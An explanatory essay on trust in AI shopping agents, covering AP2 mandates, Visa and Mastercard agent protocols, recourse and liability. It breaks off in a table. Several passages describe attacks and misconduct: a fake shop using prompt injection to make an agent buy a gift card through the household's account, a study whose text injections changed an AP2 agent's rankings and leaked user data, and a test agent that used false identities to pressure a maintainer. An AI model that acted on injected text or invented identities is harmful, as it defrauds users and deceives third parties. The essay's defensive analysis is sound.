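Much of an experienced buyer's instinct comes from evidence that sellers didn't control. Someone who has bought handbags for twenty years has opened the parcels and felt the leather. They may have friends who bought from the same shop, and they can take a suspect bag to a repairer who knows how the brand stitches its seams. An agent usually learns only that the parcel arrived. If the bag was a copy, the agent won't find out unless somebody notices and tells it.

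An agent with better judgement could do without some rules and filters, such as a rule against paying before it has an order specification or a filter for descriptions that announce an FBI investigation. It could compare prices, notice that a shop's returns policy contradicts its delivery page, and decline a deal when too much remains unclear.

Judgement can't replace information the agent doesn't have, such as whether the brand has authorised the shop. It also can't stop an honest supplier from going bankrupt the day after payment.

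A capable agent might notice that a message giving new bank details for the £20,000 order of machine parts is oddly urgent, while a less capable one would simply pay. But the supplier may really have changed banks and have an impatient bookkeeper, so the agent still has to make the phone call.

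## Authority: showing that the agent may act for someone

Like the household's agent, the shop selling the £275 handbag needs evidence about the other party. If nobody authorised the agent's order, the cardholder may get the payment reversed after the shop has posted the bag. The shop needs to know which agent placed the order, who it acts for, and whether that person allowed this purchase.

A signature can identify the agent without showing that anyone allowed the purchase. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority* that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose, or after the person who sent it has lost the right to send it. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system for checking authority, but the distinction between identity and authority is sound and isn't new. In one of their examples, a finance director still holds a permission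 that her company has since changed.

Riedl and Desai explain that, in law, a human agent's authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Someone told to send a document overnight for up to $100 may choose the courier, but if they spend $150, they may have to pay the extra $50 themselves. Software can't pay the difference, so its spending limits have to be enforced before the money is sent. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A $10 limit would have prevented this if something other than the agent's own judgement had enforced it.

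They also argue that computer science has neglected the third party, who needs to know who the principal is before deciding whether to do business with them.

### Delegation

Delegation means giving an agent part of one's own authority for a task. The scope is the part it receives, such as "buy one of these bags for up to £300". Expiry is when the permission ends by itself. Revocation is withdrawing it early, perhaps because someone in the household has already bought the bag.

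Revocation works only if the shop, or anyone else relying on the permission, finds out about it. Checking before every payment takes time, so Blackburn and colleagues would accept a recent copy of the permission's status for low-risk payments and require a live check for high-risk ones. A short expiry also helps, because a forgotten or stolen permission soon stops working.

An agent may pass authority to another agent, but no more than it has itself. If the household's agent can spend £300 until Friday, it can let a delivery agent spend £20 until Thursday, but it can't allow £400 or extend the deadline to next month. The limit must also apply to the total, because an agent that gives three helpers £300 each keeps each one within the £300 limit but puts £900 at risk. Two simultaneous requests can also exceed the limit if both are checked against the same unspent balance, so Blackburn and colleagues'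 system reserves the money before it authorises a payment.

Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues set out a general design in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One signed token identifies the user and another describes the agent. A delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do and for how long. A service can check all three without receiving the user's password. Users can describe permissions in ordinary language, but a shop can't check an instruction like "don't spend too much", so software has to turn their descriptions into precise rules.

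### The confused deputy

Even a genuine permission can serve the wrong person. In "The Confused Deputy" (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file for its debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to change that file, and the compiler had permission only because it needed to record statistics in that directory.

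A shopping agent with access to a household's accounts can make the same mistake. Suppose a fake handbag shop tells new customers to confirm their identity by buying a £50 gift card from a familiar shop and entering the code. The agent can log in to the household's account at the familiar shop, which the fraudster can't do. If the agent obeys, the familiar shop receives an order from the household's own agent through the household's own account, and has no obvious reason to refuse it.

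Hardy recommended capabilities, which combine the name of a thing with the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a file that he could write to. Similarly, the agent would get permission for one task instead of general access to an account. If it had permission to buy a particular bag but tried to buy a gift card, a shop that checked the permission would refuse the order.

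### A purchase under AP2

AP2's mandates are permissions of this kind. In 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and released version 0.2 at the same time. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2 supports purchases made while the user is away, but is still a pre-release version.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers what it may pay. Both start out open, which means that they contain conditions but no particular order. The agent later closes them by tying them to one basket. If the household wants the bag for at most £300, the purchase goes like this:

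1. The agent drafts both open mandates. The checkout mandate names the bag, and the payment mandate sets the £300 limit. Each has an expiry time and the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it.
2. An approval screen shows the contents to someone in the household, who confirms with, for example, a fingerprint. The screen's software then signs both mandates with the household's key. This software must not contain a language model.
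3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of it, including the £275 total. A hash of this record identifies the basket from then on.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Both contain the hash.
5. The household's wallet provider, which holds its card details, checks the open and closed payment mandates, including the £300 limit. It then issues a payment token. The card network may check them as well.
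6. The shop checks the checkout mandates against the basket and sends the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor checks that the token is for this basket and takes the payment. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

If someone from the household is present at the end, they see the finished basket and sign for it directly. A shop can require this if it isn't sure what the household wants. In another version of step 2, the agent's provider signs for the household using a key that the agent can't access. This is simpler, but every shop and wallet provider has to decide whether to trust the agent's provider.

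AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every language model as a potential attacker, so ordinary software must do all the checks. This assumption seems right. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), Tanusree Debi and Wentian Zhu built a working shopping agent with AP2 and used fairly simple text to change how it ranked products and make it reveal private user data. Their attacks worked on the model and didn't require forged signatures. AP2 version 0.2 came out after their paper. It limits the damage from a bad choice, but its designers don't claim that it stops an agent from choosing badly.

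That limit has some gaps. A hijacked agent might try to use the same £300 mandate for two £275 baskets at once. AP2 requires ordinary software on the agent's side to refuse a second signature until the first attempt has failed. Wallet providers and card networks may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The specification also doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so it has no rule that the authority must shrink when it is passed on. It recommends only that the agent give its user a way to manage mandates, including withdrawing them. Instead, it relies heavily on short expiry times, and the sample mandates in the documentation last for one hour.

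### Visa's and Mastercard's protocols

AP2 limits what an agent can do and relies on other protocols to establish which agent it is. Shops used to recognise automated visitors by their declared names and network addresses, but Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce* that a program can fake both. They write for Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic and sells the kind of checking they describe.

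Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has approved agents sign their web requests instead. The agent's developer registers a public key in a directory that Visa runs. When the agent asks for a page, it adds a signature covering the shop's web address and the page, the times when the signature starts and stops being valid, and a random value it uses only once. It also says whether it is browsing or paying. The shop, or a company like Cloudflare acting for it, then makes these checks:

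- The signature's start and end times include the present moment.
- Nobody has used the random value before, so this isn't a copy of an earlier request.
- The stated purpose is one that the protocol allows.
- The signature matches the request and the key in Visa's directory.

Because the signature includes the shop's address, a dishonest shop can't reuse it at another shop. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent can also send data showing whether its user already has an account with the shop, and optional payment data.

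A valid signature shows that the request came from an agent Visa has approved and that nobody altered the signed parts, but not that the agent is still following its user's wishes. Lohe and Allen describe a planned setting that would let registered agents past a shop's other bot defences. That setting would also let through a registered agent that had been taken over by a prompt injection.

Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same kind of signed request, with Mastercard's own directory. It also uses an "agentic token", a payment token that works only for a specific agent, range of merchants and consent policy, according to Eco, a payments company that compares such systems. A thief who copied the token into a different agent shouldn't be able to spend with it. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a shared record of what the user approved. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance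 wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard has given Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on agent payments.

Few of these records yet reach everyone who could use them. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a customer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, has drafted a framework for doing so. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are also trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

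### A valid mandate at a false shop

Suppose all of this works. The household has signed its mandates for the bag, with the £300 limit and no named shop. The agent then finds a clone of a real web shop, whose operator offers the bag for £275 but doesn't intend to send it.

| Question | Who checks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a registered agent? | The clone, or a company acting for it | Yes |
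| Did the household sign the open mandates, and are they still valid? | The wallet provider | Yes |
| Did the agent named in them sign the closed ones? | The wallet provider | Yes |
| Is the price within the limit? | The wallet provider | Yes, by £25 |
| Is the right bag in the basket? | The clone | Yes |
| Does the payment belong to this basket? | The clone's payment processor | Yes |

Every answer is correct, but the household still loses £275. The checks establish that the household authorised the purchase and that the records agree with each other, but not that the seller is genuine. The clone's signature on the basket is valid because the fraudster signed it with his own key. He needs an account with a payment processor, which may discover the fraud when he applies, but that check is separate from the mandate.

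Naming the real merchant in the mandate can stop a purchase from a clone shop, depending on which of AP2's two optional lists contains the name. The list of allowed merchants belongs to the checkout mandate, and the merchant checks it. An honest shop that isn't on the list would refuse the order, but a clone can ignore the list. The list of allowed payees belongs to the payment mandate. The wallet provider must compare the payee with this list before it releases a payment token, and the card network must also check the payee if it takes part. If only the real shop is on this list, the clone shouldn't get the money.

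This protection still depends on how the payee is identified and who acts as the wallet provider. In AP2, a payee entry must have an identifier and a name, but the web address is optional. A clone can write the real shop's name in its basket, so the wallet provider has to check that the money will go to the real shop's account, not just compare the text. AP2 also allows a merchant to act as a wallet provider, in which case a dishonest merchant would be checking itself again, unless the card network also checked.

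The list has to be correct, and the agent drafts it. If the agent has mistaken russell-and-bromley.com for the retailer's own site, it will put that web address in the mandate, and a person glancing at the approval screen may well sign it. The wallet provider would then enforce the mistake. The address has to come from a source that whoever runs the clone doesn't control, such as the brand's own list of shops. A household that doesn't mind which shop it uses could approve all thirty shops on such a list, though it would miss good offers from other honest sellers.

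A clone can also try to avoid the mandates by claiming that it doesn't support them. AP2 has an error message for shops that don't, after which the purchase may continue in the ordinary way. According to the documentation for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), AP2 mandates apply there only if the shop and the agent's platform both support them. If the agent then types the card number into an ordinary form, the list of allowed payees gives no protection. When a shop claims not to support mandates, the agent's software should stop and ask the household before entering the card number.

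Naming the payee in the mandate would be even more useful for the £20,000 order of machine parts. If the company has confirmed the supplier's bank account by phone, a mandate that allows payment only to that account will block a false invoice, even if the agent believes it.

### People who never chose to deal with an agent

A shop can refuse orders that come without proof, but some people receive messages from agents without ever agreeing to deal with them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that an agent under test had used false identities to pressure an open-source maintainer. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program that anyone can help write. They are often volunteers and may know contributors only by their account names.

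The false identities matter because independent requests from several people are better evidence than repeated requests from one. Inventing those people is a Sybil attack on a single person's judgement. This one incident in a test shows that an agent's claims about who it is can be false even when it has nothing to sell, though it doesn't show how often agents invent identities.

People have already done serious damage this way. In 2022, several little-known accounts complained that the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, was too slow and should hand over some control. He gave more control to a helpful contributor called Jia Tan. In 2024, an engineer discovered that someone had used Jia Tan's account to hide a back door in the program. Many researchers suspect that the complaining accounts were part of the same operation, but nobody has proved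 it.

If each message had carried signed proof of who was behind it, the maintainer in the institute's report could have counted the identities as one and contacted someone able to stop the agent. A mandate would also have shown whether that person had allowed the agent to approach the project.

But an agent pretending to be several people won't volunteer such proof. It can leave out the signature and write like a human. The proof therefore helps only if maintainers give less weight to accounts without it, which could also hurt the many honest contributors whose accounts aren't tied to their real names.

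### The privacy cost

A person can look at a handbag in a shop window without giving a name, but Lohe and Allen's example of a signed browsing request is meant to show that an agent has permission to browse a shop for a specific Visa cardholder. If a million households use the same agent and it signs with a single key, a shop can learn little about any one of them from the signature alone. The data about existing accounts is more revealing, because a shop could use it to link a household to every bag its agent looked at and didn't buy. If each household had its own key, shops could combine their records about a household even without that data.

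AP2 reduces some of this exposure through selective disclosure. In an open mandate, a hash can replace each entry on a list, and the agent reveals only the entries needed for a check. If the household has approved thirty shops, the shop that gets the order sees only its own entry. The approval screen can add decoy hashes so that the shop can't tell how many shops were approved.

The £300 limit is harder to hide. The wallet provider needs it, and in AP2's example of an autonomous purchase, the shop's payment processor also verifies the payment mandates. Some shops process their own payments, so they could see the limit. Such a shop has already signed a price of £275 and can't raise it for this order, but it might remember that the household was prepared to pay £25 more.

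The shop can show prices without knowing a name. To sell the bag, it needs proof of permission and payment, and a delivery address, which it would need from a human customer too. The maintainer mainly needs to know whether five accounts belong to one person, and can find that out without learning who the person is. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes a credential that could show this. As with Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, an issuer gives each person only one. The holder can use it to create a separate pseudonym for each website, so two websites can't match their users by comparing pseudonyms. People could also use the credential to vouch for an agent.

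That would suit the maintainer better than a public register of every agent and its owner. But a person might sell or lend a credential to someone running a hundred agents, and people the issuer can't or won't recognise couldn't get one. If the harm could be large, a pseudonym isn't enough, because the victim needs somebody to pursue. The issuer could keep the real name and release it only under a court order, though this means trusting the issuer to protect a very valuable list of names.

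Identification also gives power to whoever runs the directory. If many shops admit only agents registered with Visa or Mastercard, a small developer will need one of those companies' approval before its agent can compare prices there. A shop could avoid much of this by letting unidentified agents read its public pages at a limited speed and asking for proof only when they try to buy something.

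## Recourse: who bears the loss when a counterparty cheats

Suppose the clone shop has taken the household's £275 and sent nothing. The mandates were all valid, and nobody can find the shop's operator. The household may still get its money back from a bank or a marketplace. Recourse is the means of getting money back, or being compensated for a loss, after a deal fails.

Recourse can replace knowledge of the counterparty. A tourist who pays by credit card in a shop she will never visit again knows almost nothing about its owner, but she knows her bank and can ask it to reverse the charge if the owner cheats her. In Coleman's condition, recourse reduces the loss, *L*, without changing the probability of honesty, *p*.

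### What a refund changes

If the household can expect to recover 90% of the £275, *L* falls to £27.50. The saving is still £40, so the agent needs:

*p* > 27.50/(40 + 27.50), or about 0.41

Without recourse it needed 0.87. On average, the household recovers the same amount whether it always gets 90% back or gets everything back nine times out of ten.

| Share recovered | *L* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
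| None | £275 | 0.87 |
| 50% | £137.50 | 0.77 |
| 90% | £27.50 | 0.41 |
| 99% | £2.75 | 0.06 |

Recovering half the money makes fairly little difference, but an agent that can recover 90% hardly needs to know anything about the shop. If one in five unfamiliar shops offering this bag is fraudulent, *p* is 0.80 for a shop picked at random, which is high enough to justify buying with 90% recovery.

Recourse moves the loss to whoever funds the refunds. At a *p* of 0.80, the household gains £26.50 on average from buying, while the funder loses £49.50. Together they lose £23, the same amount the household would have lost without recourse.

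The calculation also leaves out losses that a refund doesn't cover. If the agent typed the real card number into the clone's order form, the thief may spend far more than £275 before anyone stops the card, and will still have the household's name and address after any refund. Claiming also takes time. If the household values the delay and the form-filling at £20, *L* rises to £47.50 and the threshold to 0.54.

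The household must also notice the fraud to get a refund. Suppose half of the fraudulent shops send nothing and half send copies, and the household recognises only half of the copies. A 90% refund on the frauds it notices then averages 67.5% across all frauds, and the agent needs a *p* of about 0.69.

### Four ways to pay

How much the household can recover depends largely on the payment method. The table uses British rules where countries differ. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency.

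| Method | Who can return the money | On what ground | Who then pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The card issuer, often by reversing the payment (a chargeback) | The goods never came or didn't match their description, or the cardholder didn't authorise the payment | The seller, or the seller's payment processor if he has vanished; sometimes the issuer |
| Bank transfer | The payer's bank | A fraudster tricked a consumer or very small firm into paying, up to £85,000 | The sending and receiving banks, half each, after an excess of up to £100 |
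| Marketplace guarantee | The marketplace | Its own terms, usually covering goods that don't arrive or don't match the listing | The seller if possible, otherwise the marketplace |
| Stablecoin | Only the recipient, by sending it back | None, unless the buyer arranged escrow | The buyer |

In Britain, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes a credit card issuer liable alongside the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. The handbag qualifies, but the protection can fail if an intermediary stands between the issuer and the seller.

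The bank-transfer rules, which took effect in October 2024, cover payments to a fake shop but not ordinary disputes with a real one. If the bank deducted the full £100 excess and refunded the rest, the agent would need a *p* of at least 0.71. The rules cover a consumer who is deceived, but it's unclear whether they cover one whose agent is deceived. They probably don't help the company buying £20,000 of machine parts, unless it is very small. Even if that company could recover half its money some other way, the *p* it needs would fall only from 0.95 to 0.91.

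A marketplace guarantee typically covers only payments made through the marketplace. If an agent pays a seller directly to get a lower price, it usually loses the guarantee.

Stablecoin payments protect buyers the least. The issuer can often freeze coins, for example after a court order, but freezing them doesn't return them to the buyer. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from an American banking trade group, warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose new payment systems with fewer protections. Card networks fund their protections partly through fees charged to merchants, so a shop might well offer a discount to avoid those fees. If the handbag shop took 3% off for stablecoins, the household would save £8.25 but give up its 90% refund. The discount is worth taking only if *p* is above about 0.97, but an agent that simply minimised the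 price would always take it.

Most shoppers won't think about who bears the loss when a seller cheats. Payments Dive quotes an industry speaker, Nguyen, who expects consumers to want the same protection whether their agent pays by card or from a bank account.

### An authorised payment to a seller the household didn't choose

Payment rules distinguish between two kinds of complaint: someone used the card without permission, or the cardholder bought something and the seller did not provide what was agreed. *What the EPC’s Debate on Agentic Commerce Means for Banks* (Coeckelbergs, 2026) describes the assumption behind this distinction, which is that consumers choose the merchant, the product and the way to pay, as they have until now. When an agent buys, the household has authorised a purchase but may never have heard of the seller.

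A cloned shop that sends nothing is the easy case, because non-delivery is a ground for a chargeback whoever picked the shop. Getting the money back is harder if the agent bought the wrong bag from an honest shop, because the seller has done nothing wrong. British and EU law does let consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. It's harder still if a prompt injection made the agent buy a gift card from a familiar shop and pass on the code, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered and there is nothing left to return.

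The household might then argue that it never authorised the gift card. The Consumer Bankers Association explains that American law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised debit-card payments and other electronic transfers to $50 if she reports them within two days of discovering them, and to $500 if she reports them within 60 days. The bank has to prove that she authorised a payment. But the limits may not apply if she gave her card or login to someone who then exceeded her instructions. The $50 limit for credit cards has a similar exception for anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card.

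Nobody yet knows whether connecting a card to an AI agent triggers these exceptions. Suppose a household allows its agent to spend $300 from a debit card, the agent spends $2,000, and the household reports it the next day. The household could lose the whole $2,000 if the exceptions apply, or $50 if they don't. The card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders won't pay for any unauthorised transactions, but that promise also depends on what "unauthorised" means. The association presents the question as open, even though its members are banks, which would save money if the exceptions applied.

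Credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). American credit-card rules cover goods that never arrive, for instance, while a debit-card holder depends more on the card network's rules.

If the household denies that it authorised an order, even an honest merchant ultimately loses the money unless it can produce enough evidence that the household did, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Many merchants have no accepted way to prove authorisation when an agent places the order. The firm expected them to fall back on their existing fraud controls, which block such orders.

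### Who is bound by an agent's deal

An older body of law about acting for others lies behind the payment rules. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions to the agent. An agent has apparent authority if the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal.

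Suppose the household privately gives a human assistant a £300 limit but tells a shop that he buys on its behalf. If he orders a £450 bag, he has no actual authority to spend that much. The household may still be bound by the order, because the shop had no reason to suspect a limit. If the shop had seen a mandate with the £300 limit, it couldn't reasonably have believed that he was allowed to spend more.

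AI agents don't fit this scheme neatly. According to the *Restatement*'s commentary, a computer program can't legally be an agent and is instead an instrument of its user. If it malfunctions, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

Even so, the household could be bound by a £450 order its software placed, and the software can't pay the difference as a human assistant might. The household could seek compensation from the agent's provider, but participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many people would do so over small sums. Legal costs can exceed the loss, and consumers can't negotiate the provider's terms, which often prevent them from suing as a group.

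Some losses never lead to a complaint because the buyer doesn't notice them. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent with a spending limit of $500 that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The buyer sees a purchase within the limit and has no reason to suspect an overpayment of $25. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for the principal's benefit.

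The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, already covers contracts between machines. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or read the terms. Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake only if she made it herself while dealing with someone else's program, and that program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. This doesn't seem to cover a household whose own agent orders the wrong item.

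UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country adopts it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because nobody reviewed what the software did, and a system's action normally counts as the action of the person using it. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of an agent that orders 500 apples instead of five. A greengrocer who received that order from a household should probably suspect an error, but a shop that received an order for a single handbag would have no reason to suspect that it was the wrong one.

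The best-known ruling on a firm's responsibility for its own AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the website said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt, and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

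The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a seller's chatbot that gave wrong information, not a buyer's agent that spent money. It helps households misled by a shop's AI agent. But if a court applied the same reasoning to buyers, a household couldn't get out of a bad order by blaming its own agent.

A right to compensation is little use against a fraudster who has disappeared, so contract law matters most when the seller is real and solvent. In the case of the clone, the household depends on the payment rules.

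### Proposals and promises in 2026

British regulators have begun with the firms that deploy agents. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The CMA tells businesses whose agents answer customers or process refunds that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The tribunal in the Air Canada case took the same position.

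On the buyer's side, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is working with the Treasury on new payment rules and will consider whether agents' payments require changes, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. In July, the FCA's *The Mills Review* said the central challenge is to balance enabling delegation with managing autonomy. The review recommends that the regulator lead work on how agents can be authorised and identified, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

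In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from December 2026 and treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a household that has only lost money can't use it. In the United States, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote in January that federal and most state regulators had issued no guidance specific to agents' payments, and that it expected no immediate change. In June, Representative Bill Foster said he worried about whether the law was ready for agents' payments going wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). In November, a New York enforcement attorney told the panel covered by PYMNTS that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

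*Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, a paper from six banks, proposes principles in five areas: transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The banks want agents to disclose whom they act for and which options are sponsored. They also complain that liability is unclear. According to InfoCom, they want it to reflect where risks and errors enter a transaction, and they want everyone involved to take part in the dispute. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The banks plan a further paper on putting them into practice, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

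Several errors can contribute to one loss, which makes it hard to assign liability to whoever made the error. In the clone's case, a search index listed a false address, the agent relied on it, someone in the household approved it, and a payment processor gave the fraudster an account. Assigning liability by error sounds fair, and it would suit banks, which often have to deal with the customer when an AI company made the mistake. But the legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a more useful test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which is to put the loss on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. Here that may be the processor, because it can check the shop once for all its customers.

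Merchants don't agree on who should be liable either. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers. Asked about a disputed £2,000 purchase by an AI agent, 24% said liability would depend on the circumstances, 21% favoured sharing it and 18% would hold the AI vendor responsible, according to The Green Sheet.

American Express has offered to pay for some errors itself, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. Under the terms in the company's *The next generation of commerce*, the cover will apply "in the future" to American credit cards. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it the purchase intent that the cardholder confirmed. If the purchase deviates from that intent, the cardholder must first try to return the goods. For eligible claims, American Express will cover the full price and other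 reasonable charges. It may reject claims based on subjective requests, such as for the "best" bag.

This fills the gap for a wrong bag from an honest shop, but it doesn't obviously cover buying from the clone. If the household asked for a particular bag for at most £300, and the agent ordered it for £275, the purchase matched the intent, so the household would have to raise an ordinary dispute. If the confirmed intent had named the brand's authorised shops, buying from the clone would have been a deviation, and the cover might apply. A precise instruction can therefore improve the household's recourse as well as limit what the agent does.

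### Do guarantees make buyers careless?

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. The effect can be large even if the household and its agent behave sensibly. The earlier check on 10,000 shops flagged 190 of the 200 fakes and 490 honest shops. Refusing the flagged shops was worth £32,650 to a buyer with no recourse.

With a 90% refund, refusing them saves the household only £5,225 in fraud losses and still costs it £19,600 in missed savings. The household does better by switching the check off, but whoever funds the refunds then pays another £47,025. The agent's provider may have even less reason to be careful. It decides how many checks the agent runs, and it may earn a commission on each sale while bearing none of the loss.

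An excess would restore some caution, but a flagged shop still has a *p* of 0.72, so the household would heed the flag only if it stood to lose more than about £103. A £100 excess is slightly too small, and careful victims would have to pay it too.

The guarantee would work better if it paid only when the agent had run the check and the shop had passed. The household would then risk the full £275 at a flagged shop, so the agent would refuse to buy there. At shops that passed, the household would keep its 90% refund. Refunds would cost £2,475 for the ten fakes that slipped through, compared with £49,500 for all 200. The New York attorney's proposal applies to the provider instead. If a provider earned 2% on each sale, or £5.50 on the handbag, and had to cover every fraud, its earnings would be wiped out if 2% of shops were fake.

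Guarantees can also make sellers more careful. Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi and colleagues studied eBay's introduction of buyer protection in *Reputation and Regulations* (2016). Buyers then paid a smaller premium to sellers with a badge for good service, as one would expect if recourse substitutes for reputation. But seller quality rose, and more of the poor sellers left. The researchers estimated that total welfare increased by 2.9%. Two of them worked at eBay, and the buyers were human, but this is good evidence that a guarantee need not make a market worse. It matters a great deal, though, that eBay could usually make the seller pay.

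Protection can also attract buyers who abuse it. In PaymentsJournal's *Searching for Trust in Agentic Commerce*, people from the payments industry recall that early online shops offered generous returns, saw return rates rise sharply, and later restricted customers who returned too much. This evidence is anecdotal. Agents could make the problem worse by writing false or trivial claims for almost nothing, and the Consumer Bankers Association warns that existing dispute systems may not cope with the volume. Rory Herriman, a participant in the PaymentsJournal discussion, adds that a merchant still pays to ship the wrong shoes even if a card company refunds the customer.

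### Evidence for a dispute

A conditional guarantee requires proof that the agent met the condition. Rerunning the agent won't prove this, because a language model can respond differently to the same request, so the agent's software has to record events as they happen. Payment systems, by contrast, are built to produce the same result from the same input, and *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, points out that fraud controls and legal certainty depend on this.

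The six banks want an auditable record of the customer's instruction, the authority granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). For the handbag, that record should include the web address, the results of any checks, the signed basket, the receipt, and a dated copy of the listing, since the shop can delete the word "genuine" after a complaint.

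Who keeps the record also matters. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a company's agent pays a supplier $500,000. Two days later, the supplier claims the transaction was unauthorised, while the company maintains its agent followed its mandate. Each side has its own log and could have changed it.

His proposed system computes a hash of each event and, every 60 seconds, combines the hashes into one, which it publishes on a blockchain. If anyone later alters a record, it no longer matches the published hash. In his prototype, a proof that one record belonged to a batch of 50,000 took up only 512 bytes. But a match proves only that nobody changed the record after its batch was published. A clone shop could log the dispatch of a handbag that never existed, and the false record would still match. To challenge it, the household would need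 evidence from someone else, such as the carrier's record that the parcel weighed 80 grams.

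## What safe delegation requires

A household can probably absorb the loss of £275, but a company that pays a non-existent supplier £20,000 for machine parts may find the loss much harder to absorb. Before the company lets an agent place an order that size, it needs to know how much it could lose if the agent chooses badly.

Safe delegation is an arrangement in which the expected loss from a bad counterparty stays within what the principal has accepted, even when the agent misjudges. Let *q* be the probability that the agent picks a dishonest supplier, *m* the probability that such a supplier gets past the checks that don't depend on the agent's judgement, and *E* the money the company would lose after any refund. Then:

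expected loss = *q* × *m* × *E*

Because the agent may misjudge suppliers, the company shouldn't count on a low *q*. It can set *q* to 1, as if the agent always picked a cheat, and ask whether the expected loss is acceptable. Suppose the most it will accept on this order is £200. Paying in advance with no checks gives an expected loss of £20,000. Checks that stop nine out of ten dishonest suppliers reduce this to £2,000, and so does paying only a tenth of the price before the parts arrive. The company needs both measures to reduce it to £200.

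Setting *q* to 1 exaggerates the danger from ordinary suppliers, but it is about right for an attacker who has learned how to make the agent choose him. A company that couldn't survive losing £20,000 also needs a limit on *E*, because a low average loss doesn't rule out a single loss of that size.

### Seven requirements

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Example for the machine parts |
|---|---|---|
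| An independently confirmed counterparty | The agent pays a clone of a real firm | A trade body confirms the supplier's web address and phone number |
| Bounded authority | A misled agent spends more than anyone intended | The payment provider enforces a limit per order and a monthly total |
| Checked services | A corrupt tool hides evidence or redirects money | The company approves each version of a tool before the agent uses it |
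| Information from a second source | The agent acts on a forged document | The testing laboratory confirms the quality certificate |
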